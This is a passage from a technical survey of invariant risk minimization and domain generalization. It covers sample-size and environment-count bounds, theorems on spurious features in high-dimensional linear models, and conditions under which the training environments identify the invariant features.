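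With enough noise features, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability. Logistic regression with balanced group weights can have a worst-group error below 1/4 on the same kind of data if there are no noise features.

Removing examples changes the maximum-margin classifier, but giving rare groups more weight in the loss doesn't. Sagawa and colleagues randomly discarded examples from the larger groups until all groups were the same size. For the celebrity photographs, this left 3.4% of the training data. A large network that fit all the remaining data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on everything, and their average errors were almost the same. So a model that fits every training example doesn't always rely on a spurious feature. But balancing the data this way requires knowing the spurious attribute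 of every training example.

The invariant feature in that theorem is noisy, but Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed that the maximum-margin classifier can fail even when the invariant features determine the label. They converted handwritten digits into enough random features for a linear rule to separate the classes by shape alone, then added one feature for the background color. As they strengthened the correlation between color and label in training, accuracy fell steadily on data with the correlation reversed.

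Nagarajan and colleagues call one cause *geometric skew*. Separating a few examples takes smaller weights than separating many, so a classifier can reduce its weights by using color for most images and shape mainly to correct the exceptions. If shape takes only two values, one for each class, correcting the exceptions requires weights at least as large as classifying every image by shape does, and the maximum-margin classifier ignores color.

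### The theorem for two environments

Neither result rules out a method that chooses a different rule from among those that fit the data. The theorem of Wald and colleagues covers all such methods. In their model the label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

$$x = y\mu_c + \theta\, y\mu_s + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{noise} \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

in $d$ dimensions. The invariant signal $\mu_c$ and the spurious signal $\mu_s$ are perpendicular vectors of length $r_c$ and $r_s$. The environments differ only in $\theta$, which sets the strength and sign of the spurious correlation. The training data consists of $N_1$ examples with $\theta_1 = 1$ and $N_2$ examples with some other value $\theta_2$, or $N$ examples in total. The robust error is the worst error over all $\theta$ between −1 and 1.

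With unlimited data, this would be an easy case for IRM. It has two environments, only one spurious direction and the same noise everywhere, so the linear theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues guarantees that the constraint excludes the spurious signal. Any failure here must come from limited data.

A linear classifier $w$ separates the training data with *normalized margin* $\gamma$ if

$$\frac{y_i\,(w \cdot x_i)}{\|w\|} > \gamma\,\sigma\sqrt{d} \quad \text{for every training example } i.$$

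The factor $\sigma\sqrt d$ is roughly the length of the noise in one input, so $\gamma$ measures the distance to the decision boundary relative to the size of a typical input.

The theorem applies to any $N_1$ and $N_2$ above 65, any margin $\gamma \le 1/(4\sqrt N)$ and any target error $\varepsilon > 0$. For each such choice there are values of $r_c$, $r_s$, $\sigma$ and $d$ that make three claims true, each with a probability of at least 99%:

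- A two-stage algorithm learns a classifier with robust error below $\varepsilon$ from the training data.
- The average of $y_i x_i$ over the training data separates that data with a margin above $1/(4\sqrt N)$.
- Any classifier that a method learns from the training data, and that separates it with margin $\gamma$, has a robust error of at least 1/2.

The claim about the two-stage algorithm shows that the problem is not too hard for every method, and the claim about the average shows that a separating classifier exists. The last claim treats the directions of $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ as random and unknown to the learner. It holds for every learning method, regardless of the penalty or how the method uses the environment labels.

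The conditions on the problem limit what the theorem says about real data. The value of $\theta_2$ can be only slightly negative, above

$$-\frac{N_1\gamma}{\sqrt{288\,N_2}}.$$

For $N_1 = 800$, $N_2 = 100$ and the largest allowed margin, this is about −0.04. The training data therefore can't include an environment in which the spurious correlation clearly reverses, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the balanced data of Sagawa and colleagues. Their balancing corresponds to two environments of equal size with $\theta = 1$ and $\theta = -1$, whose spurious contributions cancel. $\theta_2$ must also be clearly below 1, because otherwise the two environments can't be used to tell which signal is spurious.

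Both signals must be weak, with squared lengths of at most a small constant times $\sigma^2 d/N$. The inputs are then mostly noise and nearly perpendicular to one another. The spurious signal also has to be the stronger of the two, by a factor that depends on the margin and the sample sizes:

$$\frac{r_s^2}{r_c^2} \ge C\left(1 + \frac{\sqrt{N_2}}{N_1\gamma}\right),$$

where $C$ is a constant. Finally, the dimension must be much larger than the number of examples. The noise is then long overall but small in any one direction, so a classifier that knew $\mu_c$ would be almost perfect, even though a few hundred examples reveal little about where $\mu_c$ points.

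### Why a large margin requires the spurious signal

The average score of an example with $y = 1$ is $w\cdot\mu_c + \theta\,(w\cdot\mu_s)$. If $w\cdot\mu_s \ge w\cdot\mu_c$, this average is zero or negative at $\theta = -1$, and the error there is at least 1/2. The proof shows that a learned classifier with a margin of $\gamma$ must satisfy this inequality.

The argument starts by splitting $w$ into a combination of the training inputs and a part perpendicular to all of them. The perpendicular part has no effect on the training scores. It could help on new data if it pointed along $\mu_c$, but the training data contains no information about the direction of $\mu_c$ outside the span of the inputs. A learner can only guess that direction, and in $d$ dimensions a guess of length 1 typically has an inner product of about $r_c/\sqrt d$ with $\mu_c$. This is negligible for large $d$, so only the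 part of $w$ inside the span matters.

That part can be written as

$$w = \sum_i \beta_i\, y_i x_i.$$

In units where $\sigma\sqrt d = 1$, each input has a length of about 1 and is nearly perpendicular to the others. If we also scale $w$ so that $\sum_i \beta_i^2 = 1$, the margin on example $i$ is roughly $\beta_i$. A margin of $\gamma$ on all the data therefore requires every $\beta_i$ to be about $\gamma$ or more.

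Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the sums of these weights in the two environments. When $\theta_2 = 0$, only the examples from environment 1 contain the spurious signal, so

$$w\cdot\mu_s \approx r_s^2 B_1, \qquad w\cdot\mu_c \approx r_c^2\,(B_1 + B_2).$$

The margin requirement gives $B_1 \ge N_1\gamma$, and because the squared weights add up to 1, $B_2$ can't exceed $\sqrt{N_2}$. Therefore

$$\frac{w\cdot\mu_s}{w\cdot\mu_c} \ \ge\ \frac{r_s^2/r_c^2}{1 + \sqrt{N_2}/(N_1\gamma)}.$$

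The condition on the signal strengths makes the right side at least 1. Each example in the large environment needs some weight of its own, and that weight adds a small amount of $\mu_s$. The full proof bounds the approximation errors and finds the smallest possible spurious contribution by solving a convex optimization problem.

One example is the classifier whose weight vector is the average of $y_i x_i$, with $N_1 = 800$, $N_2 = 100$, $\theta_2 = 0$ and $r_s = 2r_c$. The inner product of this vector with $\mu_c$ is about $r_c^2$, and with $\mu_s$ it is about $\tfrac{800}{900}r_s^2$, or $3.56\,r_c^2$. The average score of an example with $y = 1$ is then about $4.56\,r_c^2$ in environment 1, $r_c^2$ in environment 2 and $-2.56\,r_c^2$ in a reversed environment with $\theta = -1$. In a high enough dimension the noise in these scores is small, so the classifier is almost always right in both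 training environments and almost always wrong in the reversed one. Its overfitting is benign by the usual standard, which covers only new data from the training environments.

An invariant classifier that separates the training data exists. The vector $\mu_c$ has a robust error below $\varepsilon$, so when $\varepsilon$ is small enough it almost certainly classifies every training example correctly, and its margin can exceed $\gamma$. But most of $\mu_c$ lies outside the span of the training inputs, so no algorithm can use the data to tell it apart from the many other classifiers with a similar or larger margin.

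### Fitting two numbers on held-out data

The two-stage algorithm begins by splitting each environment's data into halves. It averages $y_i x_i$ over one half of each environment, which gives one classifier per environment, $w_1$ and $w_2$. It then uses the held-out halves to choose the coefficients in

$$w = v_1w_1 + v_2w_2.$$

These coefficients maximize the total score for the correct labels, subject to the invariance constraint that the average output for examples with $y = 1$ is the same in both environments. Huh and Baidya's reciprocal principle equalizes the same kind of average.

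In this model the average output for $y = 1$ is $w\cdot\mu_c + \theta_e\,(w\cdot\mu_s)$ in environment $e$. Since $\theta$ differs between environments, the two averages can be equal only if $w\cdot\mu_s = 0$. Each $w_e$ contains about $\theta_e$ times the spurious signal, so the constraint amounts to

$$\theta_1v_1 + \theta_2v_2 = 0.$$

With $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0$, the algorithm sets $v_1$ to about 0 and uses only the classifier from environment 2. With $\theta_2 = 0.5$, it subtracts half of $w_1$ from $w_2$. This removes the spurious signal and leaves half of the invariant one.

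The high dimension does little harm in the second stage, because the algorithm fits only two numbers. It can estimate them well from a few dozen held-out examples, which two numbers aren't enough to memorize. The solution also violates the margin requirement that made the other classifiers fail. A margin of $\gamma$ requires a positive weight for every example from environment 1, but these examples get a weight of zero when $\theta_2 = 0$ and a negative weight when $\theta_2 = 0.5$.

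Wald and colleagues describe the resulting classifier as non-interpolating. When $\theta_2 = 0.5$, it makes training errors because the negative weights outweigh the weak invariant signal on the environment 1 examples used in the first stage. When $\theta_2 = 0$, those examples get almost no weight, so the classifier may fit every training example, but with a margin below $\gamma$. The theorem fixes $\gamma$ first and then finds a problem in which that margin is harmful, but it doesn't provide a single problem in which every classifier with zero training error fails. It also covers the maximum-margin classifier, because the average of $y_i x_i$ has a margin above $1/(4\sqrt N)$ and the maximum margin is at least as large.

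### Tests on simulated data and Waterbirds

Wald and colleagues simulated the problem with 800 examples at $\theta = 1$, 100 at $\theta = 0$, and a spurious signal twice as long as the invariant one. They repeated the experiment with 15 random seeds and increasing dimension. They compared ERM and the two-stage algorithm with five invariance methods: IRMv1, the variance penalty, two methods that match feature distributions, and one that minimizes the loss in the worst training environment.

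In low dimensions, the five methods had a lower robust error than ERM. As the dimension grew, the methods began to separate the training data and lost this advantage. The two-stage algorithm continued to learn robust classifiers and didn't fit all the training data. These results agree with the theorem, but the test favored the algorithm because the data came from the model Wald and colleagues designed it for.

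Like the experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, the Waterbirds test used random features from a fixed network. The goal was to equalize the false-negative rate (the share of positive examples the classifier misses) between pictures with water and land backgrounds. In small models, adding a penalty on the gap between the two rates to standard training reduced that gap. Once the model had around 1,000 random features, it fit all the training data and the penalty made little difference.

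In the two-stage version, Wald and colleagues trained one classifier per background, then combined the two using the same penalty. The penalty reduced the gap by about 20% on average, and the reduction didn't shrink as the number of features grew. That figure compares the two-stage method with and without its penalty, so it doesn't show how much the method improves on standard training. The second stage also reused the training data instead of using held-out data. The separate classifiers may already have fit that data too well, so the algorithm's guarantee doesn't apply, and holding data out might have produced a larger reduction.

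### When the spurious signal is weaker or the model is nonlinear

The requirement that the spurious signal be stronger isn't just a convenience for the proof. When $\theta_2 = 0$, the average of $y_i x_i$ has a robust error of at least 1/2 only if

$$\frac{r_s^2}{r_c^2} \ge \frac{N}{N_1}.$$

When the two environments have 800 and 100 examples, the squared spurious signal must be at least 1.125 times the squared invariant signal. When they are the same size, it must be at least twice as large. For the theorem to cover every method that reaches the margin $1/(4\sqrt N)$, the ratio must be $2.5\,C$ for the unequal environments and about $6.7\,C$ for the equal ones. The theorem is therefore harder to apply to balanced environments, because the invariant signal must be much weaker relative to the spurious one.

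The theorem is also limited because it uses random directions, which leave out any prior knowledge of $\mu_c$. A learner already biased toward $\mu_c$, perhaps from earlier training to recognize shapes, could choose an invariant classifier that also separates the data. The theorem shows only that a learner can't find such a classifier from the two training environments alone. Retraining just the last layer of a deep network uses this kind of prior knowledge, because the network has already learned the features.

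Wald and colleagues left nonlinear models to future work. The random features in their Waterbirds test are nonlinear functions of the image, but the trained part of the model is linear, so the test is weak evidence about networks that learn their own features. The argument about the span of the inputs doesn't apply directly to those networks, because training changes the features and therefore the span. The positive results on benign overfitting in neural networks don't settle the question either, because they concern accuracy on the training distribution, where even the average of $y_i x_i$ can do well.

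## How much data invariance learning needs compared with ordinary training

Limited data can make an invariance constraint fail even when the model is too small to memorize the training data. The number of examples in each environment determines how accurately a learner can measure a correlation, and the number of environments determines which spurious features the constraint can exclude. Having more of one therefore doesn't make up for having too few of the other.

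### Exact constraints and sampling noise

Suppose shape matches the label 75% of the time in each of two countries. In samples from those countries, it might match 74.5% and 75.5% of the time, and the exact IRM constraint would then rule out shape. It could also rule out a constant representation, because the share of each label differs slightly between samples too.

Kamath and colleagues illustrated the problem with their two-bit example, where $\alpha$ is the error rate of the shape bit and $\beta_e$ that of the color bit. They first set $(\alpha, \beta_e)$ to $(0.25, 0.1)$, $(0.25, 0.2)$ and $(0.25, 0.3)$ in three training environments. Scalar IRM, which requires only a zero gradient, then finds the invariant predictor $0.5X_1$. To imitate finite samples, they changed the values to $(0.245, 0.105)$, $(0.255, 0.195)$ and $(0.251, 0.302)$, and scalar IRM instead returns the predictor that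 always outputs zero. The change is realistic, since an error of 0.005 in $\alpha$ is typical for a sample of 7,500 examples.

This happens because each environment adds an equation. An odd predictor has only two unknown outputs, but the three original equations are redundant and have a nonzero solution. The change removes the redundancy, and only the zero predictor satisfies all three equations, even among predictors that aren't odd. The first two altered environments alone still allow one nonzero odd predictor, but it outputs 0.32 when the bits agree and 0.48 when they disagree, instead of 0.5 for both.

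With unlimited data, therefore, extra environments can only help this constraint exclude spurious features, but with finite samples they can also make it exclude the invariant predictor. Extra examples reduce the mismatch between the equations but don't remove it.

### Allowing for noise

A finite penalty weight $\lambda$ avoids this collapse. In the altered environments, the predictor $0.5X_1$ has gradients of −0.005, 0.005 and 0.001, so the sum of their squares is about 0.00005. Its total training loss is 1.13, compared with 1.5 for the zero predictor. The IRMv1 objective is therefore lower for $0.5X_1$ than for the zero predictor as long as $\lambda$ is below about 7,300.

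But training with a fixed $\lambda$ also tolerates small real violations of invariance, however much data there is. Kamath and colleagues suggest that increasing $\lambda$ at the right rate as the number of examples $n$ grows may recover the solution for unlimited data. They don't give a rate, but one can be estimated roughly. Sampling noise gives an invariant predictor a gradient of about $1/\sqrt n$, and so a penalty of about $\lambda/n$. If $\lambda$ grows more slowly than $n$, for example as $\sqrt n$, this penalty vanishes while the penalty for any fixed real violation grows without limit. This estimate assumes that the model can't memorize the data. Even then, increasing $\lambda$ leads only to the scalar solution, which may itself depend on color.

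In their 2020 comparison of ERM and IRM, Ahuja and colleagues instead set a tolerance directly, minimizing the loss among predictors whose average squared gradient is at most $\varepsilon$. Squaring a gradient measured on a sample overestimates the true value, because the noise is squared too. They avoided this bias by pairing the examples in each environment and multiplying the two gradients in each pair.

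For an invariant predictor, the error of the paired estimate shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, whereas the squared average gradient shrinks as $1/n$. The bounds below use the paired estimate, so they may require more examples than IRM needs in practice.

### Bounds on the number of examples

The bounds of Ahuja and colleagues are simplest when the learner chooses among a finite number $H$ of predictors. Let $L$ be the largest possible loss and $L'$ the largest possible derivative of the loss with respect to the dummy scale. With probability at least $1-\delta$, ERM comes within $\nu$ of the lowest expected training loss if the total number of examples exceeds

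$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2H}{\delta}.$$

For IRM with tolerance $\varepsilon$, and no assumption about the kind of shift, the corresponding number is

$$\max\left\{\frac{16L'^4}{\kappa^2},\ \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\right\}\log\frac{4H}{\delta},$$

where $\kappa$ is the smallest distance between any predictor's true penalty and $\varepsilon$. The sample has to place every predictor on the correct side of the tolerance, because wrongly admitting or excluding one could change the solution. If even one predictor's penalty is close to $\varepsilon$, the required number becomes very large.

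IRM's general bound is higher than ERM's, but the two methods may be learning different predictors. The comparison is more informative for a specific kind of shift:

| What shifts | Method | Sufficient number of examples | Approaches the ideal predictor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | ERM | $\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2H}{\delta}$ | Yes |
| Inputs only | IRM | The larger of $\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4H}{\delta}$ and $\frac{16L'^4}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}$ | Yes |
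| Link to a confounder or an effect of the label | ERM | $\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2H}{\delta}$, for its own solution | No |
| Link to a confounder or an effect of the label | IRM | $\frac{16L'^4}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2H}{\delta}$ | Yes, with enough environments |

If only the inputs shift, the average label given the whole input is the same in every environment, and both methods converge to it. The predictor with the lowest loss also satisfies the invariance constraint, so the sample only needs to be large enough to show that this one predictor meets the tolerance, and the term with $\varepsilon$ doesn't depend on $H$. For a large class of predictors, the remaining difference is a factor of 2 inside the logarithm. With a million predictors and $\delta = 0.05$, this factor raises the bound by 4%.

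If the spurious features are effects of the label, or share a hidden cause with it, more examples only bring ERM closer to the wrong predictor. For linear models, Ahuja and colleagues proved that IRM's coefficients come within $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the ideal ones, given a number of examples that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Halving the distance therefore takes 16 times as many examples. The number ERM needs grows at the same rate when only the inputs shift.

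This guarantee also assumes diverse environments. The assumption implies the 2019 condition for a rank-1 representation, which requires at least 20 environments when there are 10 inputs. All these results are upper bounds on the data needed, so they don't prove that either method fails with less.

### Experiments with different sample sizes

Ahuja and colleagues tested the comparison on the original Colored MNIST and several variants, all with the color correlation reversed in the test. In one variant every label was correct, and the researchers created the link by keeping some combinations of digit and color more often than others, so only the inputs shifted. In a confounded variant, color depended on whether the label had been flipped, not on the label itself. The test error rates, averaged over 10 runs, were:

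| Training images | Inputs only: ERM | Inputs only: IRM | Original: ERM | Original: IRM | Confounded: ERM | Confounded: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.3% | 42.8% | 78.0% | 77.1% | 65.2% | 65.6% |
| 5,000 | 23.9% | 28.9% | 75.2% | 74.9% | 67.9% | 67.6% |
| 10,000 | 15.8% | 14.8% | 74.7% | 60.4% | 66.9% | 59.3% |
| 30,000 | 9.9% | 11.2% | 69.9% | 49.6% | 67.3% | 47.0% |
| 60,000 | 8.2% | 9.6% | 72.0% | 32.8% | 67.6% | 44.9% |

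With correct labels, ERM's error fell from 47% to 8% as the amount of data grew, and IRM's fell about as much. In the original and confounded versions, ERM barely improved. IRM improved, but had no advantage over ERM at 5,000 images. Even with 60,000, its error was well above the best possible 25%, and in the confounded version it was only slightly better than guessing. In a version that mixed both mechanisms, the final error was 59.7% for ERM and 32.8% for IRM.

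In these experiments, Ahuja and colleagues chose the penalty weight on held-out images from the training environments, so it didn't depend on test data. But they took the network and the timing of the penalty from the 2019 experiment, whose IRM settings came from a search that used the test environment. They also trained IRM for 1,000 steps and ERM for 100 passes through the data. Some of IRM's advantage could therefore come from differences in training.

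Their regression experiments show more clearly that examples can't replace environments. The model had 10 inputs and two training environments, and the researchers measured the squared distance between the learned and ideal coefficients. When half of the inputs were effects of the label, ERM's distance fell from 1.57 with 50 examples to 0.75 with 1,000, and was 0.77 with 2,000. IRM's fell from 0.82 to 0.53, and was 0.54 with 2,000. IRM was closer to the ideal predictor, but neither method improved after 1,000 examples. IRM may have stopped improving because two environments are far fewer than the 20 that the theorem requires. The penalty could also have been too weak, since the largest weight they tried was 0.1.

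When only the inputs shifted, ERM's distance with 2,000 examples was 0.018 and IRM's was 0.035. In the confounded version, IRM's distance was much smaller with 50 examples (0.59 compared with 1.48), but both methods reached 0.07 with 2,000. Ahuja and colleagues attribute the equal result at 2,000 to the small bias ERM happens to have in that setup.

### How many environments make invariance likely to last

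The 2019 theorem guarantees invariance in every new environment, but only if the training environments are in general position. Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai (2022), in *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations*, replaced this condition with random sampling. They assumed that the training environments and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution over environments. (Parulekar and Shakkottai had also found an error in the proof of the linear bound of Ahuja and colleagues, who then corrected it without changing their main findings.)

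The data comes from a linear causal model with $n$ variables and a target. An environment can set a variable to a fixed value (a *hard intervention*) or change how strongly its causes affect it (a *soft intervention*). The target's mechanism never changes. A representation selects and weights some of the variables. It is approximately invariant if the gradient of the loss with respect to a fixed classifier has length at most $\varepsilon$ in every training environment.

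Fixing the classifier in advance makes the proof possible, because whether a representation passes the test in one environment then doesn't depend on the other environments. Each representation therefore divides the environments into those where it passes and those where it fails. Learning theory measures the complexity of such a collection of divisions by its *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of environments that the representations can divide in every possible way. The squared length of the gradient is a linear function of products of pairs of second moments. With $n$ variables there are about $n^2$ second moments and $n^4$ such products, so the VC dimension is of order $n^4$.

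A standard theorem then gives the number of environments, up to a constant factor:

$$\frac{n^4 + \log(1/\delta)}{\delta'}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training environments, a representation that is approximately invariant in all of them fails in at most a fraction $\delta'$ of new ones. The result is stated for all such representations at once, but the standard theorem behind it applies only to each one separately.

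For 10 variables and $\delta' = 0.1$, the formula gives about 100,000 environments, far more than the 20 that can be enough under the 2019 conditions. The number is smaller when the interventions are restricted. The $n^4$ in the formula becomes $k^4$ if they only set the values of $k$ particular variables, and $d^{4k}$ if they are soft interventions on $k$ variables with at most $d$ direct causes each.

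Each environment also needs about $n^3/\varepsilon^2$ examples, up to constants and logarithms, and the guarantee for new environments then has a tolerance of $2\varepsilon$. More examples make the test of invariance stricter, and more environments reduce the share of new environments where the representation may fail.

That share can include the environments that matter most. In one example from the paper, $X_1$ always equals 1, and each later variable in a chain either copies the one before it or, with probability 1/2, becomes 0. The target depends on the last variable. If any variable in the chain becomes 0, the last one is 0 too, so the average target stays the same and $X_1$ looks like an invariant predictor. This fails only when every later variable copies the one before it, which has probability $1/2^{n-1}$. With 21 variables, that is about one environment in a million. A learner will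 probably never see it in training, and the guarantee allows such a rare failure. The robust error, however, depends on the worst environment regardless of its probability.

Parulekar and colleagues tested their result on a causal model with seven variables, including the target, and interventions on three of them. They used 3 to 20 training environments with 200,000 examples each. Most of the approximately invariant subsets remained approximately invariant in most of 100 new environments, though less often when the new environments came from a different distribution. For hard interventions on three variables and $\delta' = 0.1$, the bound would be about 810 environments times a constant, so it appears pessimistic. But 200,000 examples per environment is generous for seven variables, so the experiment provides little evidence about small samples.

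### Environments that arrive one at a time

ERM looks better under a different measure of success. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) models learning as a repeated game. In each round, the learner chooses a predictor, an adversary chooses an environment, and the learner incurs the loss and can update its predictor. The learner tries to minimize *regret*, its total loss minus that of the best single predictor in hindsight.

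The adversary builds each environment by mixing a fixed set of distributions with weights that add up to 1. In interpolation the weights must be nonnegative, while in extrapolation each can be as low as $-a$. This distinction has little effect in a single round, because the adversary has only a few extreme choices to consider in either case. For example, if the losses on two distributions are 0.2 and 0.4, the worst interpolation puts all its weight on the second and has a loss of 0.4. With $a = 0.5$, the worst extrapolation has weights of −0.5 and 1.5 and a loss of 0.5.

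Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, over many rounds, extrapolation is exponentially harder to compute than interpolation but doesn't require many more environments. They also proved that ERM, or a version of it with added noise, has the lowest possible worst-case regret for both tasks as a function of the number of environments seen, so improving on it requires further assumptions.

This is compatible with ERM's permanent bias when spurious features are effects of the label. The game doesn't assume that any feature is invariant, and it compares the learner with one fixed predictor over the same sequence of environments rather than with the best robust error. The learner can also update after a bad round. The limit on negative weights also matters, because reaching the Colored MNIST test environment from the two training environments takes weights of −7 and 8. The proofs also assume a strongly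 convex loss, which deep networks generally don't have.

### A proposed guarantee for small samples

Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, considers ERM with a penalty on the size of the predictor, not an invariance penalty. For $E$ environments with $N$ examples each, the paper bounds the gap between the average loss in new environments and the training loss by

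$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2EN}} + 2\sqrt2\,M\,\bar d.$$

Here $\beta$ limits how much the training loss can change when one environment is replaced, $M$ is the largest possible loss, and $\bar d$ is the average distance between the training and new distributions. A stronger penalty lowers $\beta$, so Zheng recommends one when data is scarce but does not say how to choose the penalty's weight.

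The proof of the first term mistakenly multiplies the allowed error by $EN$ on only one side of a standard inequality. Without this mistake, the term would be $EN$ times larger, so the proof doesn't establish the claimed benefit of more data.

The distance term doesn't shrink with more examples, so it limits the result even if the first term is correct. For the original Colored MNIST environments, the differences in color reliability alone make this term at least 1.6 times the largest possible loss. The bound therefore gives no information about the failure that IRM was meant to prevent.

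## When the training environments determine the invariant features

More examples and more environments help only if the training distributions contain enough information to single out the right predictors. Invariant features are *identifiable* if exact knowledge of the training distributions, together with stated assumptions, determines them uniquely. An algorithm may still fail to find identifiable features. In the two-bit problem with a shape error rate of 0.1, two environments determine the invariant predictor, but IRMv1 can return a different one. In the Gaussian example with spurious means $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, the training distributions lack the necessary information, so no algorithm can tell $p \cdot z_s$ from an invariant feature if the input is an unknown mixture of the features.

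### Continuous and analytic change

No guarantee can cover every possible environment, because in some of them nothing learned in training holds. Kamath and colleagues restricted the environments by letting a parameter $\theta$, made up of one or more numbers, determine the distribution of inputs and labels. For the cow photographs, $\theta$ might be the latitude. They then asked when invariance at the training values of $\theta$ carries over to all other values.

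The training environments may not determine the invariant features even if the distribution changes continuously with $\theta$. The counterexample is a version of the two-bit problem in which $\theta$ runs from 0 to 1. Up to $\theta = 1/4$, shape's error rate stays at 0.1 and color's rises as $1.2\,\theta$. Beyond that point, color's error rate stays at 0.3 and shape's rises as $1.2\,\theta - 0.2$. Suppose a learner sees all of the uncountably many environments with $\theta$ below 1/4. Shape is 90% accurate in every one and color's accuracy varies, so the learner settles on $0.8X_1$, which uses only shape. At $\theta = 0.9$, shape is wrong 88% of the time.

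The result changes if the probabilities are *analytic* functions of $\theta$, meaning that near every point they equal a power series. Polynomials, exponentials and sines are analytic. The values of such a function on any interval, however short, determine it everywhere, so an analytic error rate that is constant up to $\theta = 1/4$ can't rise afterwards.

Kamath and colleagues proved that if there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, and the probability of each combination is analytic in $\theta$, then almost any two training environments are enough for the exact IRM constraint. Every predictor that satisfies it in those two environments satisfies it in all of them. The exceptional pairs have measure zero, so someone who drew the two values of $\theta$ from a continuous distribution would have no chance of hitting one. (The theorem also assumes that the possible values of $\theta$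 form a connected open set.)

The proof works by counting the groups into which a representation can sort the inputs. For a group $S$, the average label is a ratio of analytic functions, $n_S(\theta)/d_S(\theta)$. If it varies at all, then

$$n_S(\theta_1)\,d_S(\theta_2) = n_S(\theta_2)\,d_S(\theta_1)$$

holds only for a set of pairs with measure zero. A finite input space has finitely many groups, so the exceptions for all groups together still have measure zero. In the earlier example with two three-valued inputs, the nine possible inputs form 511 groups. Kamath and colleagues checked them with a computer algebra program and found only 37 whose average label doesn't depend on $\theta$. Almost any two environments expose the other 474.

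The argument fails for scalar IRM, which requires only a zero gradient. For any one predictor the gradient is analytic in $\theta$, but there are infinitely many predictors, and their combined exceptions may not be negligible. Kamath and colleagues therefore proved the result for scalar IRM only when the training values of $\theta$ form a set of positive measure, such as an interval.

Each environment gives one equation, while the predictor has a separate output for every possible input. With many inputs, two equations leave a large family of zero-penalty predictors, and a third environment can exclude some of them. In some cases, though, a finite number of environments is enough to find the predictors that have zero penalty in every environment. If $\theta$ is a single number and the probabilities are polynomials of degree $k$ in it, so is the gradient. A polynomial of degree $k$ that is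 zero at $k+1$ points is zero everywhere, so any $k+1$ environments with different values of $\theta$ are enough. The two-bit problem has $k = 1$ when only color's error rate varies, so two environments identify all its zero-penalty predictors, including those that use color.

### How much analyticity assumes

The theorem needs only two environments, while the linear results require more environments than spurious dimensions. They differ because Gaussian features take infinitely many values. Although the Gaussian model is analytic in its means and variances, one can choose $p$ from a continuous range of directions so that the representation matches the training environments exactly. Kamath and colleagues extended their theorem to infinite input spaces only for training sets of positive measure, and they didn't know whether finitely many environments could be enough. The Gaussian example shows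 that two are not enough in general.

If the features were rounded to finitely many values, the theorem would apply to the example, but the problem wouldn't be much easier. The average label given the rounded $p \cdot z_s$ would almost certainly differ between the environments, but the difference could be tiny. There are $2^{196}$ possible black-and-white images of 14 by 14 pixels, and $2^{2^{196}}$ possible groups of those images. Many groups will nearly match in any two environments, and a finite sample isn't enough to distinguish a near match from an exact one.

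The counterexample can also be made analytic by replacing the corner at $\theta = 1/4$ with a smooth bend about 0.01 wide. The error rates of shape at $\theta = 0.05$ and $\theta = 0.15$ then differ by about $5 \cdot 10^{-7}$. With unlimited data the constraint would reject shape, as the theorem guarantees, but detecting the difference would take hundreds of billions of examples. In practice the learner would still choose $0.8X_1$, which would still fail at $\theta = 0.9$.

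Analyticity also rules out most new inputs. If an input's probability is analytic in $\theta$ and zero throughout an interval, it is zero everywhere, so the theorem doesn't cover a country whose photographs are the first to show cows on beaches. It also doesn't cover abrupt changes, such as a hospital replacing its scanner.

### Recovering the hidden features

Images are nonlinear mixtures of hidden features, so one approach is to recover the features before deciding which are invariant. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gave conditions under which this is possible. In the paper's model, the observation is $f(X)$ plus noise, where $X$ contains the hidden features and $f$ maps different features to different observations. The function $f$ and the distribution of the label given its direct causes are the same in every environment, and there are no hidden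 confounders beyond the features themselves.

The main assumption is about the distribution of the features given the label $Y$ and the environment $E$:

$$p(X \mid Y, E) = \frac{Q(X)}{Z(Y,E)}\,\exp\big(T(X) \cdot \lambda(Y,E)\big).$$

Here $T(X)$ is a list of $k$ functions of the features, and the label and environment affect only their weights $\lambda$ (and the normalizing constant $Z$). For a Gaussian feature $x$, the functions are $x$ and $x^2$. Each feature needs at least two functions of its own, and a neural network can supply additional functions that describe how the features depend on one another.

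The training data must then include $k+1$ combinations of label and environment for which the $k$ differences between the weights $\lambda$ at one combination and at each of the others are linearly independent. If two models produce the same data, their log densities agree for every combination. Subtracting the log density at one combination from the log density at each of the others cancels $Q$ and the terms that come from $f$, leaving $k$ linear equations that relate the two models' versions of $T$. Because the differences in $\lambda$ are linearly independent, these equations determine $T$ up to a linear transformation.

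Lu and colleagues showed that, under further conditions on smoothness and noise, unlimited data determines each feature except for its position in the list and a transformation of its scale. A method might recover temperature as the third feature instead of the first, and on a curved scale instead of in degrees. This ambiguity is harmless for a flexible classifier, which can undo the transformation.

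With ten hidden features, $k$ is at least 20, so the data must include at least 21 combinations of label and environment. If the label has two values, that requires at least 11 environments. A label with many values can supply more combinations, and Lu and colleagues point out that the environments are unnecessary if the label alone has enough values.

This condition requires the distribution of the invariant features to vary too. In the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the invariant features have the same variance for both labels and in every environment. The weight on their squares therefore never changes, so the differences in $\lambda$ can't be linearly independent, however many environments there are. Iterative feature matching and subspace recovery rely on this stability, so they suit data that the theorem excludes.

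Recovering the features doesn't reveal which of them cause the label. Lu and colleagues look for pairs of features that become more dependent once the label is known, as two causes of the same effect often do. They claim that this happens only if both features are causes, but there are exceptions. Let $X_1$ have variance 1, and let

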